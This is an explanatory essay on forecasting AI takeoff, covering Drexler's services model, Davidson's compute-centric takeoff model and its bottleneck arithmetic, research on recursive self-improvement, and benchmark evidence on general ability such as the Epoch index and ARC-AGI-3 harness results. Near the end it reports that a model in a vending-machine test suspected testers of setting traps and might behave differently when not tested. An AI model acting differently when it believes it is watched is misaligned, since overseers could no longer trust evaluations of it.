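In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report and concluded that its abstract model of how people develop and organise AI fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had pictured specialised systems for specialised services, but one general technology could provide many different services. He argued that this generality helps specialisation, because developers can adapt a broad model to a narrow role with some extra training or just instructions.

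He made two larger concessions. His report had argued that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. He conceded that language models had weakened that argument "significantly (but not decisively)", because they put a wide range of abilities into one system. He also thought that general agents might be easier to reach than he had supposed, and that people would probably develop them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones. He expected the best systems to combine several models.

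His verdict on the abstract model is fair but generous. Much of the report describes how AI work could be organised, and this description is hard to prove wrong because it fits both a thousand separate programs and one model playing a thousand roles. The more specific expectations have a mixed record. Developers still release fixed versions and train their successors separately, though Hassabis wants continuous learning partly to end this separation between learning and use. Developers also increasingly use AI in their own research, without relying on a model that rewrites itself. But the most capable systems turned out to be broad, and companies now compete to sell agents, for which Drexler saw little practical need.

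Drexler's most important error for forecasting was to expect separate systems for separate tasks. A forecaster who shared that expectation in 2019 would have estimated a separate date for each task, and would have been surprised when a single generation of models improved at translation, programming and medicine together. The error does not affect Drexler's argument for acceleration, since AI can speed up AI research whether it is one model or many.

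### One model or many?

Barnett still credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs rather than one unified entity, which started an argument in the discussion of his post. A critic answered that there were millions of AIs only in a trivial sense, because the copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, were identical. They had the same memories and largely the same values, received the same upgrades and had no factions. Yudkowsky had always assumed that an AI would copy itself, and had treated well-coordinated copies as one agent. Drexler had expected a world of separate parts, but instead a few companies each had one big model.

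Barnett agreed that GPT-4 was more general and less modular than Drexler's report suggested. But he noted that copies of GPT-4 did not coordinate with one another toward long-term goals, and that each did a bounded job for a user. He compared them to human assistants, who have very general abilities but whose firms still divide the work among them. He also noted that a model's values can vary with its instructions. The critic expected those values to depend more and more on training, which all the copies share.

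The two were partly using different tests. Shared memories and values make coordination easier, but they do not show that copies are coordinating. Two identical programs given opposing sides of a lawsuit would work against each other. Quite different narrow systems could act as one if a coordinating program gave them a common goal and controlled what each did. To decide whether many AIs amount to a single agent, an observer would have to look at what they do together, not just at their internal designs.

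In a more recent version of the dispute, Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, criticises what he calls the "single genius model" of AI progress. He points out that a model costs money to run and can take in only a limited amount of information at once. He also argues that most human innovation comes from cooperation and competition, and that people overrate individual intelligence. If the same is true of AI, a collection of specialised agents should do better than one model used for everything.

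His opponents reply that people cooperate in this way because of limits that machines do not share. Nobody can copy a lawyer's training into a doctor's head, so the two have to specialise and trade, but a developer can copy a model's learned parameters as easily as any other file. They also point out that the leading general models are the best at nearly every task that AI does well. When somebody builds a specialised model that beats them at law or medicine, the next general model usually overtakes it. These critics conclude that an economy of separate AI services would make no sense.

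Krier's defenders answer that a leading model may be the best at every task but not at every task at once, because each job requires different information, such as a company's internal documents or the history of a project. Putting all of that into one model's context soon fills it. Training it in permanently might work, but nobody has fully solved how to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones. The critics think the amount of job-specific information is usually small. They argue that most people become competent in a new job within three years, and that much of what they learn is general professional skill that the AI would already have.

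The participants nearly agreed that one network might be able to learn any job quickly, but they still disputed whether one running system could hold the knowledge for all jobs at once. The first point matters more for the speed of automation. If a single model can learn any job in a week, different jobs will be automated at around the same time, even if each copy of the model only ever does one job.

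The remaining dispute affects milestones that require a single system. Suppose a firm runs a thousand copies of one model, each with its own documents and job, and together they do everything the firm's staff once did. People who count the underlying model as the system would say that one system can do all the work, while those who count each running copy separately would say that none can do more than a thousandth of it.

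## Davidson's model of takeoff as the automation of one task after another

Drexler argued that AI would speed up AI research a little at a time, but he did not estimate how fast. Tom Davidson did in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of the economy's mental work to all of it, rather than concentrating on one date for AGI. His median estimate was about three years.

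### From 20 per cent of tasks to all of them

Davidson counts cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, this includes looking at the leak and deciding how to fix it, but not the physical labour. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if firms would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and working methods, and could make them within a year if they made it a priority. To be able to automate the task, AI also needs enough computing power to run a copy for every worker it would replace. Davidson counts the tasks AI could automate, whether or not firms have automated them, so the share could reach 100 per cent before anyone had lost a job.

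Davidson calls the starting point of 20 per cent fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless cars could be enough to reach a starting point of 5 per cent, and by 50 per cent AI might already have transformed the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and workers received about half of it, so 20 per cent of their work was worth about $10 trillion.

The endpoint resembles full automation of labour, but excludes purely physical work and doesn't require a single system to do everything. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a shorter post about the report, Davidson writes that AGI could be one unified system or many working together. If the ten tasks in the invented example had equal value and were all cognitive, takeoff would last from year 3 to year 41, and the single system built in year 47 would not change those dates.

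### The loop

Davidson assumes that the share of tasks AI can do depends on the effective compute in the largest training run. This is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms become twice as efficient, chips give 1.5 times as much computing per dollar and the budget triples, effective compute rises ninefold. Each increase feeds the next:

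1. A larger training run produces AI that can do a larger share of tasks.
2. AI takes over part of the research on algorithms and chips, and part of the work in the wider economy.
3. Research advances faster, and a richer economy can pay for more chips.
4. The next training run therefore uses more effective compute.

Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can do a few per cent of tasks. World spending on AI chips then doubles about every three years, and developers devote a rapidly growing share of those chips to the largest training run, up to a cap. From past data, he estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields roughly five doublings of computing per dollar, and that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields roughly 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

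Davidson connected compute with tasks by guessing how much compute training would take with the algorithms of 2020. His guess was about 10³⁶ FLOP for AGI (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) and 10³² for AI that could do 20 per cent of tasks. He calls the difference between the two, here a factor of 10,000 or four orders of magnitude, the effective FLOP gap. He thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

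### How wide the gap is

Davidson based his estimate of the gap partly on language models. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing as training GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more increases of that size. Since 300 × 300 is 90,000, this suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude.

Comparing human brains suggests a smaller gap. In the data Davidson uses, a 10 per cent larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. If that continued, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, which he thinks would be enough to close the gap. A model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. Davidson admits this is a heroic extrapolation. It also treats ability as a single quantity, although a machine can be excellent at some work and poor at most. Such a machine could reach 20 per cent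 early, which would widen the gap.

The other evidence is just as indirect. If AI can learn the first 20 per cent of tasks from problems that take ten seconds, but needs month-long problems to learn the rest, the gap could exceed five orders of magnitude. But firms often struggle to automate part of a job without reorganising the rest, so AI might not be useful for even 20 per cent of tasks until it could do nearly all of them, which would make the gap small.

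Sceptics can also point to chess, Go and checkers, where programs took decades to cross the range of human ability, and ask why AI should cross it for most valuable work in less than ten years. Davidson answers that those programs had less investment behind them, mostly used older methods and did not help to improve themselves. He adds that the relevant range is narrower, because people who are paid to do a job differ less in ability than beginners and champions do. These replies are reasonable, but they don't establish four orders of magnitude rather than seven, so the estimate is still a guess.

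### The forecast of 2023

With four orders of magnitude to cross at an average of half an order a year, takeoff would last eight years. That calculation includes only rising human investment. Davidson then added further obstacles and the effects of AI automation, and finally uncertainty about the inputs.

| Calculation | Years from 20 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 |
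| Human investment only, with more obstacles | 12 |
| Best-guess inputs, with AI automation | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 |

The fall from twelve years to five has a simple explanation. Let *x* be the share of the gap still to cross, and suppose that research goes 1/*x* times as fast because AI has taken over the rest. At a constant speed, covering the last 0.8 of the gap takes 0.8 units of time. At the increasing speed, it takes

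∫ *x* d*x* from 0 to 0.8 = 0.8² / 2 = 0.32

This is 2.5 times as fast, and twelve years divided by 2.5 is a little under five. The full simulation is far more complicated, but Davidson found that it gave almost the same ratio.

The middle 80 per cent of the simulated takeoffs lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years, assuming that full automation happens by 2100. Davidson's own range was wider. He kept the median of three years, but gave a 10 per cent chance to a takeoff of less than about four months and another 10 per cent to one of more than 20 years, because sudden jumps in ability could shorten it and practical delays could lengthen it. He also expected AI to become far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks within a year of AGI.

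The simulations gave 2043 as the median date for full automation of cognitive tasks. Lowering the typical training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP moved the date to about 2034 and shortened takeoff to 1.7 years. If the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap also brings AGI earlier but makes takeoff slower, because helpful systems appear sooner and have longer to speed up research.

In Davidson's model, a takeoff lasting a few years doesn't require a sudden breakthrough. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still too steep to ski down. The model also doesn't require one project to leap ahead of the others, which was the main point of dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson.

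### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A task that still needs people limits how much the loop can speed up. As with the shrinking human share of research in Drexler's argument, if AI makes a share *f* of the work instant and the rest is unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*)

Much of the speedup comes from automating the last tasks. If a project takes 100 hours, automating 90 of them makes it ten times as fast, and automating nine of the remaining ten makes it ten times as fast again.

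The calculation assumes that extra output from the automated tasks is useless. Sometimes it isn't. A laboratory with unlimited programming might run thousands of crude experiments and rely less on a scientist's judgement about which one to try. Economists represent this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If *T*ᵢ is the amount done of task *i*, and there are *n* equally important tasks, output is

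*Y* = [(*T*₁^ρ + *T*₂^ρ + … + *T*ₙ^ρ) / *n*]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Let every task start with one unit of human labour, so that *Y* = 1. AI then takes over a share *f* of the tasks and does *a* units of each. The displaced workers move to the tasks that remain, each of which now gets 1/(1 − *f*) units. Output becomes

*Y* = [*f* × *a*^ρ + (1 − *f*)^(1 − ρ)]^(1/ρ)

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and *a*^ρ shrinks towards zero as firms add AI workers. Output then approaches a ceiling of

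1 / (1 − *f*)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

Davidson's best guess was ρ = −0.5, which gives σ = 2/3 and an exponent of 3. The table shows the largest factor by which unlimited AI labour could multiply output under different assumptions.

| Share automated | σ = 0 (no substitution) | σ = 1/3 | σ = 2/3 (Davidson) | σ of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.95 | No ceiling |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 8 | No ceiling |
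| 90% | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | No ceiling |

With a finite number of AI workers, the differences are smaller but still large. If AI does half the tasks and produces 100 units of each, output rises to 51 times its old level if tasks are perfect substitutes, about 6 times with Davidson's value, and 2 times with no substitution. A forecaster who thinks more translation can make up for a shortage of nurses will therefore expect much more from partial automation than one who doesn't.

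The largest figures in the table also leave out the limits set by machinery. In Davidson's full model, some tasks require physical equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AGI without any additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. The computing power needed for experiments similarly limits software research.

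### One general agent or a series of tools

Davidson's model can represent both views of progress, depending on the width of the gap. Suppose the share of tasks AI can do rises steadily with each tenfold increase in effective compute. If the gap is one order of magnitude, a single tenfold increase takes AI from 20 per cent of tasks to 100 per cent. At half an order of magnitude a year, that takes two years even without help from AI. Translators, accountants and programmers would all face capable machines at almost the same time, as if one general agent had arrived. If the gap is eight orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase adds only ten percentage points, and closing the gap at the same pace takes 16 years, which would look to the people affected like one new tool after another.

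But a forecaster can't infer the kind of system from the pace of automation. One general model that improves gradually would also automate tasks one after another. And if firms have trouble automating parts of jobs, separate tools might all become useful at about the same time.

The model also assumes more generality than its list of tasks suggests. In the model, effective compute in the largest training run determines how many tasks AI can do, so training one bigger system brings skills in many fields. If every skill needed its own data and engineering, a bigger training run for a programming tool would not help AI read X-rays. Davidson says in a footnote that his model fits many narrow AIs working together better than one general AI. That may be true of how AI does the work, but the link between compute and tasks resembles the way a general learner would improve, or at least a foundation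 model that developers adapt to each job.

Davidson acknowledges that his model leaves out data, which is an important omission. He says takeoff could be slower if data takes a long time to collect, or faster if it does not. He suggests that a fuller model might have a combined gap, which developers could cross with more computing or better data. Such a model could give a much wider spread of dates for automating physical skills and specialised jobs than a single compute threshold does.

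### Letting the model choose the investment

Davidson's assumptions about investment are also weak, and he calls them "hacky". He assumes that spending jumps at a point he chooses. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) keeps his FLOP gap but calculates investment within the model. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, chips, research and other equipment to give people the best consumption over time. The planner builds more AI when it looks profitable, though expanding too quickly costs extra. Users can change the gap and the other inputs in an online version.

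*GATE* also allows two extremes for displaced workers, who either move freely to the remaining tasks or can never change tasks. If AI automates half of all tasks and nobody moves, the ceiling at Davidson's value of σ falls from 8 times to 4 times. If there is also no substitution between tasks, there is no gain, because the remaining tasks still have the same number of workers.

At its default setting of ρ = −0.65, *GATE* produces very fast growth well before full automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the economy could grow by more than 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, while growth above 30 per cent a year needs roughly 50 to 70 per cent automation. The first result is compatible with the ceiling formula, which, leaving equipment aside, allows output to rise to about 2.5 times its starting level at 30 per cent automation. Five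 years of 20 per cent growth would reach that level.

The planner is not very realistic, however. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that under the default settings the planner immediately puts 20 per cent of world output into AI investment, and that the model lets software alone replace people at every task, including physical ones. Both assumptions make the gains too fast, while leaving out progress in technologies other than AI makes them too slow. Users can lower investment by reducing the planner's perceived return on research or by making the planner unsure whether full automation is possible. *GATE* still omits data as an input and the creation of new kinds of task, and it uses one fixed value for how easily tasks substitute for one another. It addresses the complaint about investment but does not reduce the uncertainty about the gap.

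### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Economists have since tried to find out whether AI's contribution to research is enough to keep progress accelerating. In Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, acceleration counts as self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no further growth in human researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. The condition is that three effects multiply to more than 1:

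(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate the last effect at 6.5. The middle effect must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

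Algorithms that are 10 per cent more efficient add about 0.6 points to the index. At the threshold, each point raises research productivity by 15 per cent, so 0.6 points raise it by roughly 10 per cent, which is just enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next improvement. If AI helps less than this, the process slows down unless people add more researchers or computing.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

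The fourfold figure comes from people judging their own productivity, and the economists think it is very likely too high. They also point out that human labour is only part of research, so total research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity does. Both corrections would move the estimate further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

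The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. Changing that figure alone raises the return to research to ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate would exceed. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, though, which would raise the threshold again. The finding that the loop isn't yet strong enough is therefore the best reading of limited data, and a plausible change to one input can reverse it. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

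Davidson's forecast could still be right if this condition is not met, because he expected people to keep increasing investment throughout takeoff. His simple calculation gave eight years with no help from AI, and a loop too weak to sustain itself could still shorten that. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI did all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. In their simple simulation, growth then accelerates without limit within six years, partly because higher output pays for more research. This result does not contradict the condition, because Cunningham and colleagues were estimating the strength of the loop while people still do much of the work.

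### Where acceleration could stop

An acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the training process until another part limits further progress. Suppose training has two steps, each using half the computing, and AI learns to improve only the second. Even if the second step comes to need no computing, training is only twice as efficient, and progress then stalls until someone improves the first. The bottleneck formula gives the same twofold gain when *f* is 50 per cent.

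They also separate the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities the rest of the economy needs. AI research often gives quick, checkable results, such as whether a program runs faster. A system could become superb at this work and remain mediocre at jobs where success is hard to measure or data is scarce. The loop would then accelerate AI research, but other tasks would be automated much more slowly. Davidson allowed for AI research to be somewhat easier to automate than other work, but he assumed that the resulting effective compute would raise the share of tasks automated across the economy. If it doesn't, his takeoff could begin with very rapid progress in software and mathematics and still take decades to reach 100 per cent. Narrow progress might also help automate other work, for example by leading to a method that lets AI learn new jobs from far fewer examples.

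There is a further problem with effective compute itself. In Davidson's equation, doubling the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect as doubling the amount of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others that contradicts this, because algorithms have improved more for large training runs than for small ones. As an extreme case, they consider

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

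where *C* is ability, *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles *C* from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. An army of AI researchers with brilliant ideas would then still have to wait for chips.

Another possible explanation for the evidence is that researchers looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more computing power. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for different ones. Nobody has tested this at the frontier. The answer matters for the speed of takeoff because developers can adopt a better algorithm within weeks, while new chip factories and data centres take years to build.

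## Benchmark evidence on whether one ability lies behind many skills

In Davidson's model, a single quantity, effective compute, determines how many tasks AI can do. The economists who later examined his loop also measured ability with a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If one ability lies behind many skills, AI should reach the human level in most kinds of work at about the same time. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, provide some evidence on this, because researchers have run hundreds of models on dozens of them.

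### One scale for models and tests

Most benchmarks are useful only briefly. At first every model scores close to zero, and a year or two later the best models all score close to 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by estimating the abilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks together, with the formula

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

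Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises with ability. The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent.

On their scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Suppose both take two invented tests, each with α = 4, one with a difficulty of 1.5 and the other 2.8.

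| | Easy test (*D* = 1.5) | Hard test (*D* = 2.8) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (*C* = 1.60) | 60% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (*C* = 2.65) | 99% | 35% |

Any model better than GPT-5 would score about the same as it on the easy test, and any model worse than GPT-4 would score about the same as it on the hard test. But a third model that was given only the hard test and scored 50 per cent must have an ability of 2.8, so it can be compared with a model that was given only the easy test. This works if enough other models were given both tests to show how much the tests differ in difficulty. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

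The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 on the published index, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. Because both fixed points are AI models, no score on the index corresponds to "human-level". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that combining so many tests also makes the result hard to interpret.

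The formula also assumes that each model has a single ability, and it would produce a number for that ability even if the assumption were badly wrong. Suppose one model has an ability of 3 in programming and 2 in vision, and another has the reverse. On tests with a difficulty of 2.5 and α = 4, each model scores 88 per cent in its strong field and 12 per cent in its weak one. The formula would give both models an ability of about 2.5 and predict a score of 50 per cent on every test.

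The evidence for one ability is therefore that the formula's predictions match the real scores quite well. The formula accounts for an average of 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. Some of the errors follow a pattern, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google on other media.

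### How fast the index rises

The best available models gained about 0.55 units a year on the original scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly 13 to 16 points a year on the published index, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used for the conversion. The latest models are slightly ahead of this pace. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scores 173.4. That is 23 points above GPT-5, released 15 months earlier, or a gain of about 19 points a year, although a rate calculated from two models can easily be off by several points.

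Ho and colleagues also found that yearly growth nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. But when they ran the same procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that any claim about acceleration needs a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of ability, and that benchmarks may only put models in the right order. If three successive models score 100, 110 and 120, progress looks steady. If the same models were instead scored 100, 110 and 130, progress would seem to have sped up, though the ranking is unchanged. The index is therefore better evidence about which models are ahead than about whether progress is accelerating.

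### One large factor and a small one

Another way to look for a common ability is to estimate from the data how many factors there are. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied it to publicly available language models. The first component accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together for about 97 per cent. The researchers interpreted the first as general capability, and the next two as having more to do with reasoning and programming.

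Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeats this analysis with newer and more varied tests. Its first component accounts for only about half the variation in scores, probably in part because of this variety. The component's listed weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model that scores high on the component tends to do well at science questions, programming, games and mathematics.

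The second component is only borderline significant. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it are all versions of Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The remaining components look like noise.

Many models had not taken many of the tests, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores behind these figures from five similar models. This makes the figures less reliable and may make the scores look more orderly than they are.

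### Why skills could rise together without a common cause

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. The deep world corresponds to the general-agent model of progress and the contingent one to the tools model, except that the tools all come inside one product.

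The passage of time is a large part of the problem. Among children aged four to fourteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. AI models are similar. Suppose that a model's score for each of two skills is the sum of a trend that depends on its release date and a separate part that has nothing to do with the other skill. If the trend has variance *V* across the models and each separate part has variance 1, the correlation between the skills is

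*V* / (*V* + 1)

The two skills are connected only because developers improved both over the years. With *V* = 4, the correlation between them is 0.8. If a researcher compares only models from a period half as long, *V* falls to 1 and the correlation to 0.5. With a quarter of the original period, the correlation is 0.2.

Real correlations are about as high as in the first case. Epoch AI finds median correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between pairs of benchmarks, whether or not both are in the same category, and warns that general ability is closely tied to release date and training compute. In a related post, Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher when the models tested span many years, because models released years apart differ at almost any task.

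A fairer comparison would hold the data and methods constant and change only the size of the model. Ho and colleagues made roughly this comparison using three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four members. Within a family, estimated ability rose with the logarithm of training compute. This fits the deep world, because nobody did extra work on particular skills for the larger models. But the training text already contained programs, mathematics and foreign languages, and a larger model learns more from all of it. The result shows that more computing power can raise many skills covered by the training data, but it is weak evidence about skills outside that data.

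The choice of benchmarks may also make AI look more uniform than it is. Tests have to be cheap to mark, which favours mathematics, programming and questions with definite answers. Developers can also train models by trial and error most easily in these fields, since a computer can check the answers. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful work. If ability is uneven mainly between work that is easy to grade and work that isn't, a correlation among easily graded tests can't reveal that unevenness.

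Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic focused on programming agents, and the resulting models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data, such as simulated tasks for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy this data if one general improvement raised performance on every task, although training on it might itself produce broad gains.

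The two worlds can look the same to a forecaster for years before they diverge, because developers can keep adding skills as long as investment grows. In the contingent world, though, skills that nobody pays for will not improve, and a fall in investment would slow progress on every skill.

### Uneven gains in current models

Recent models improve by very different amounts on different tests. Scores from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* and from thezvi show this for Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, even though both come from the same company and product line.

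| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (control of a simulated two-armed robot) | 27.6% | 64.9% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 55.8% | 67.6% |
| ProgramBench (programming) | 87.6% | 85.6% |

The robot score is the most interesting. Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and Anthropic reports improvement even on robot tasks that the model had never explicitly trained on. One would expect this if general learning overtakes specialised tools. But the gain is much larger than on the other tests, which suggests that Anthropic may have worked on robotics in particular. Training on many other robot tasks could also have helped the model with the ones it hadn't trained on.

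Models also differ in what they are good at. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives separate versions of the Epoch index for mathematics and software. Astra scored 166 overall in September, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where Fable 5.1 had 167. At 15 points a year, Astra's six-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress. This small difference counts somewhat in favour of a common ability, at least among the skills that benchmarks measure.

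The unevenness is much greater on other measures. When Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's score rose by four points on the overall Epoch index. It did not rise on another composite, the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but it rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports the Artificial Analysis and ARC-AGI-3 results, along with declines in banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

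A model can also lead a composite index without scoring highest on most of its tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google's model first on a later version of the index in October 2026, though the model came first on only four of the nine tests.

Performance at real jobs lags behind all of these. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch index, tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. On one test of legal work, Fable 5.2 scored 7.2 per cent and Astra 8.6. Fable 5.2 also did poorly at running a simulated vending-machine business, paying 40 per cent more for its stock. The testers attributed the poor result partly to caution, since the model placed small orders and missed bulk discounts. They also found that it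 suspected them of setting traps, so it might behave differently in a real business.

Ethan Mollick calls this uneven profile "jagged AGI". In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, and he thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition. From a single request, it turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console and wrote six games for it, though he could find no public instructions for the conversion. He says it is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks, and that these failures are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

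### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Epoch AI suggests telling the deep and contingent worlds apart by testing models on something unusual that they have not seen in training. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this. Its small turn-based games have no instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with the median person who completed the level.

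When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2 per cent in July. OpenAI then objected to the official testing software. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. When the reasoning was kept and old material was summarised instead of deleted, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

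In September ARC Prize ran Astra on two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long histories. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
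|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did almost equally well at every effort setting. Without it, more effort usually helped, but even at maximum effort Astra scored 34 points below its worst result with the adapter. Astra seems to have struggled on the Standard harness mostly because it lost track of what it had learned, rather than because it couldn't work out the games. With the adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

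In its launch post, OpenAI claimed that Astra had reached the ceiling of the test at 99.9 per cent. Many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol got its score on the Standard harness. As TNW points out in correcting its own coverage, the proper comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large gain in one generation.

ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested, in a statement that OpenAI included in the launch post. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it declined to claim that Astra had this ability. The games in the test have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike most of what people have to learn. The foundation had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

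### Which system took the test

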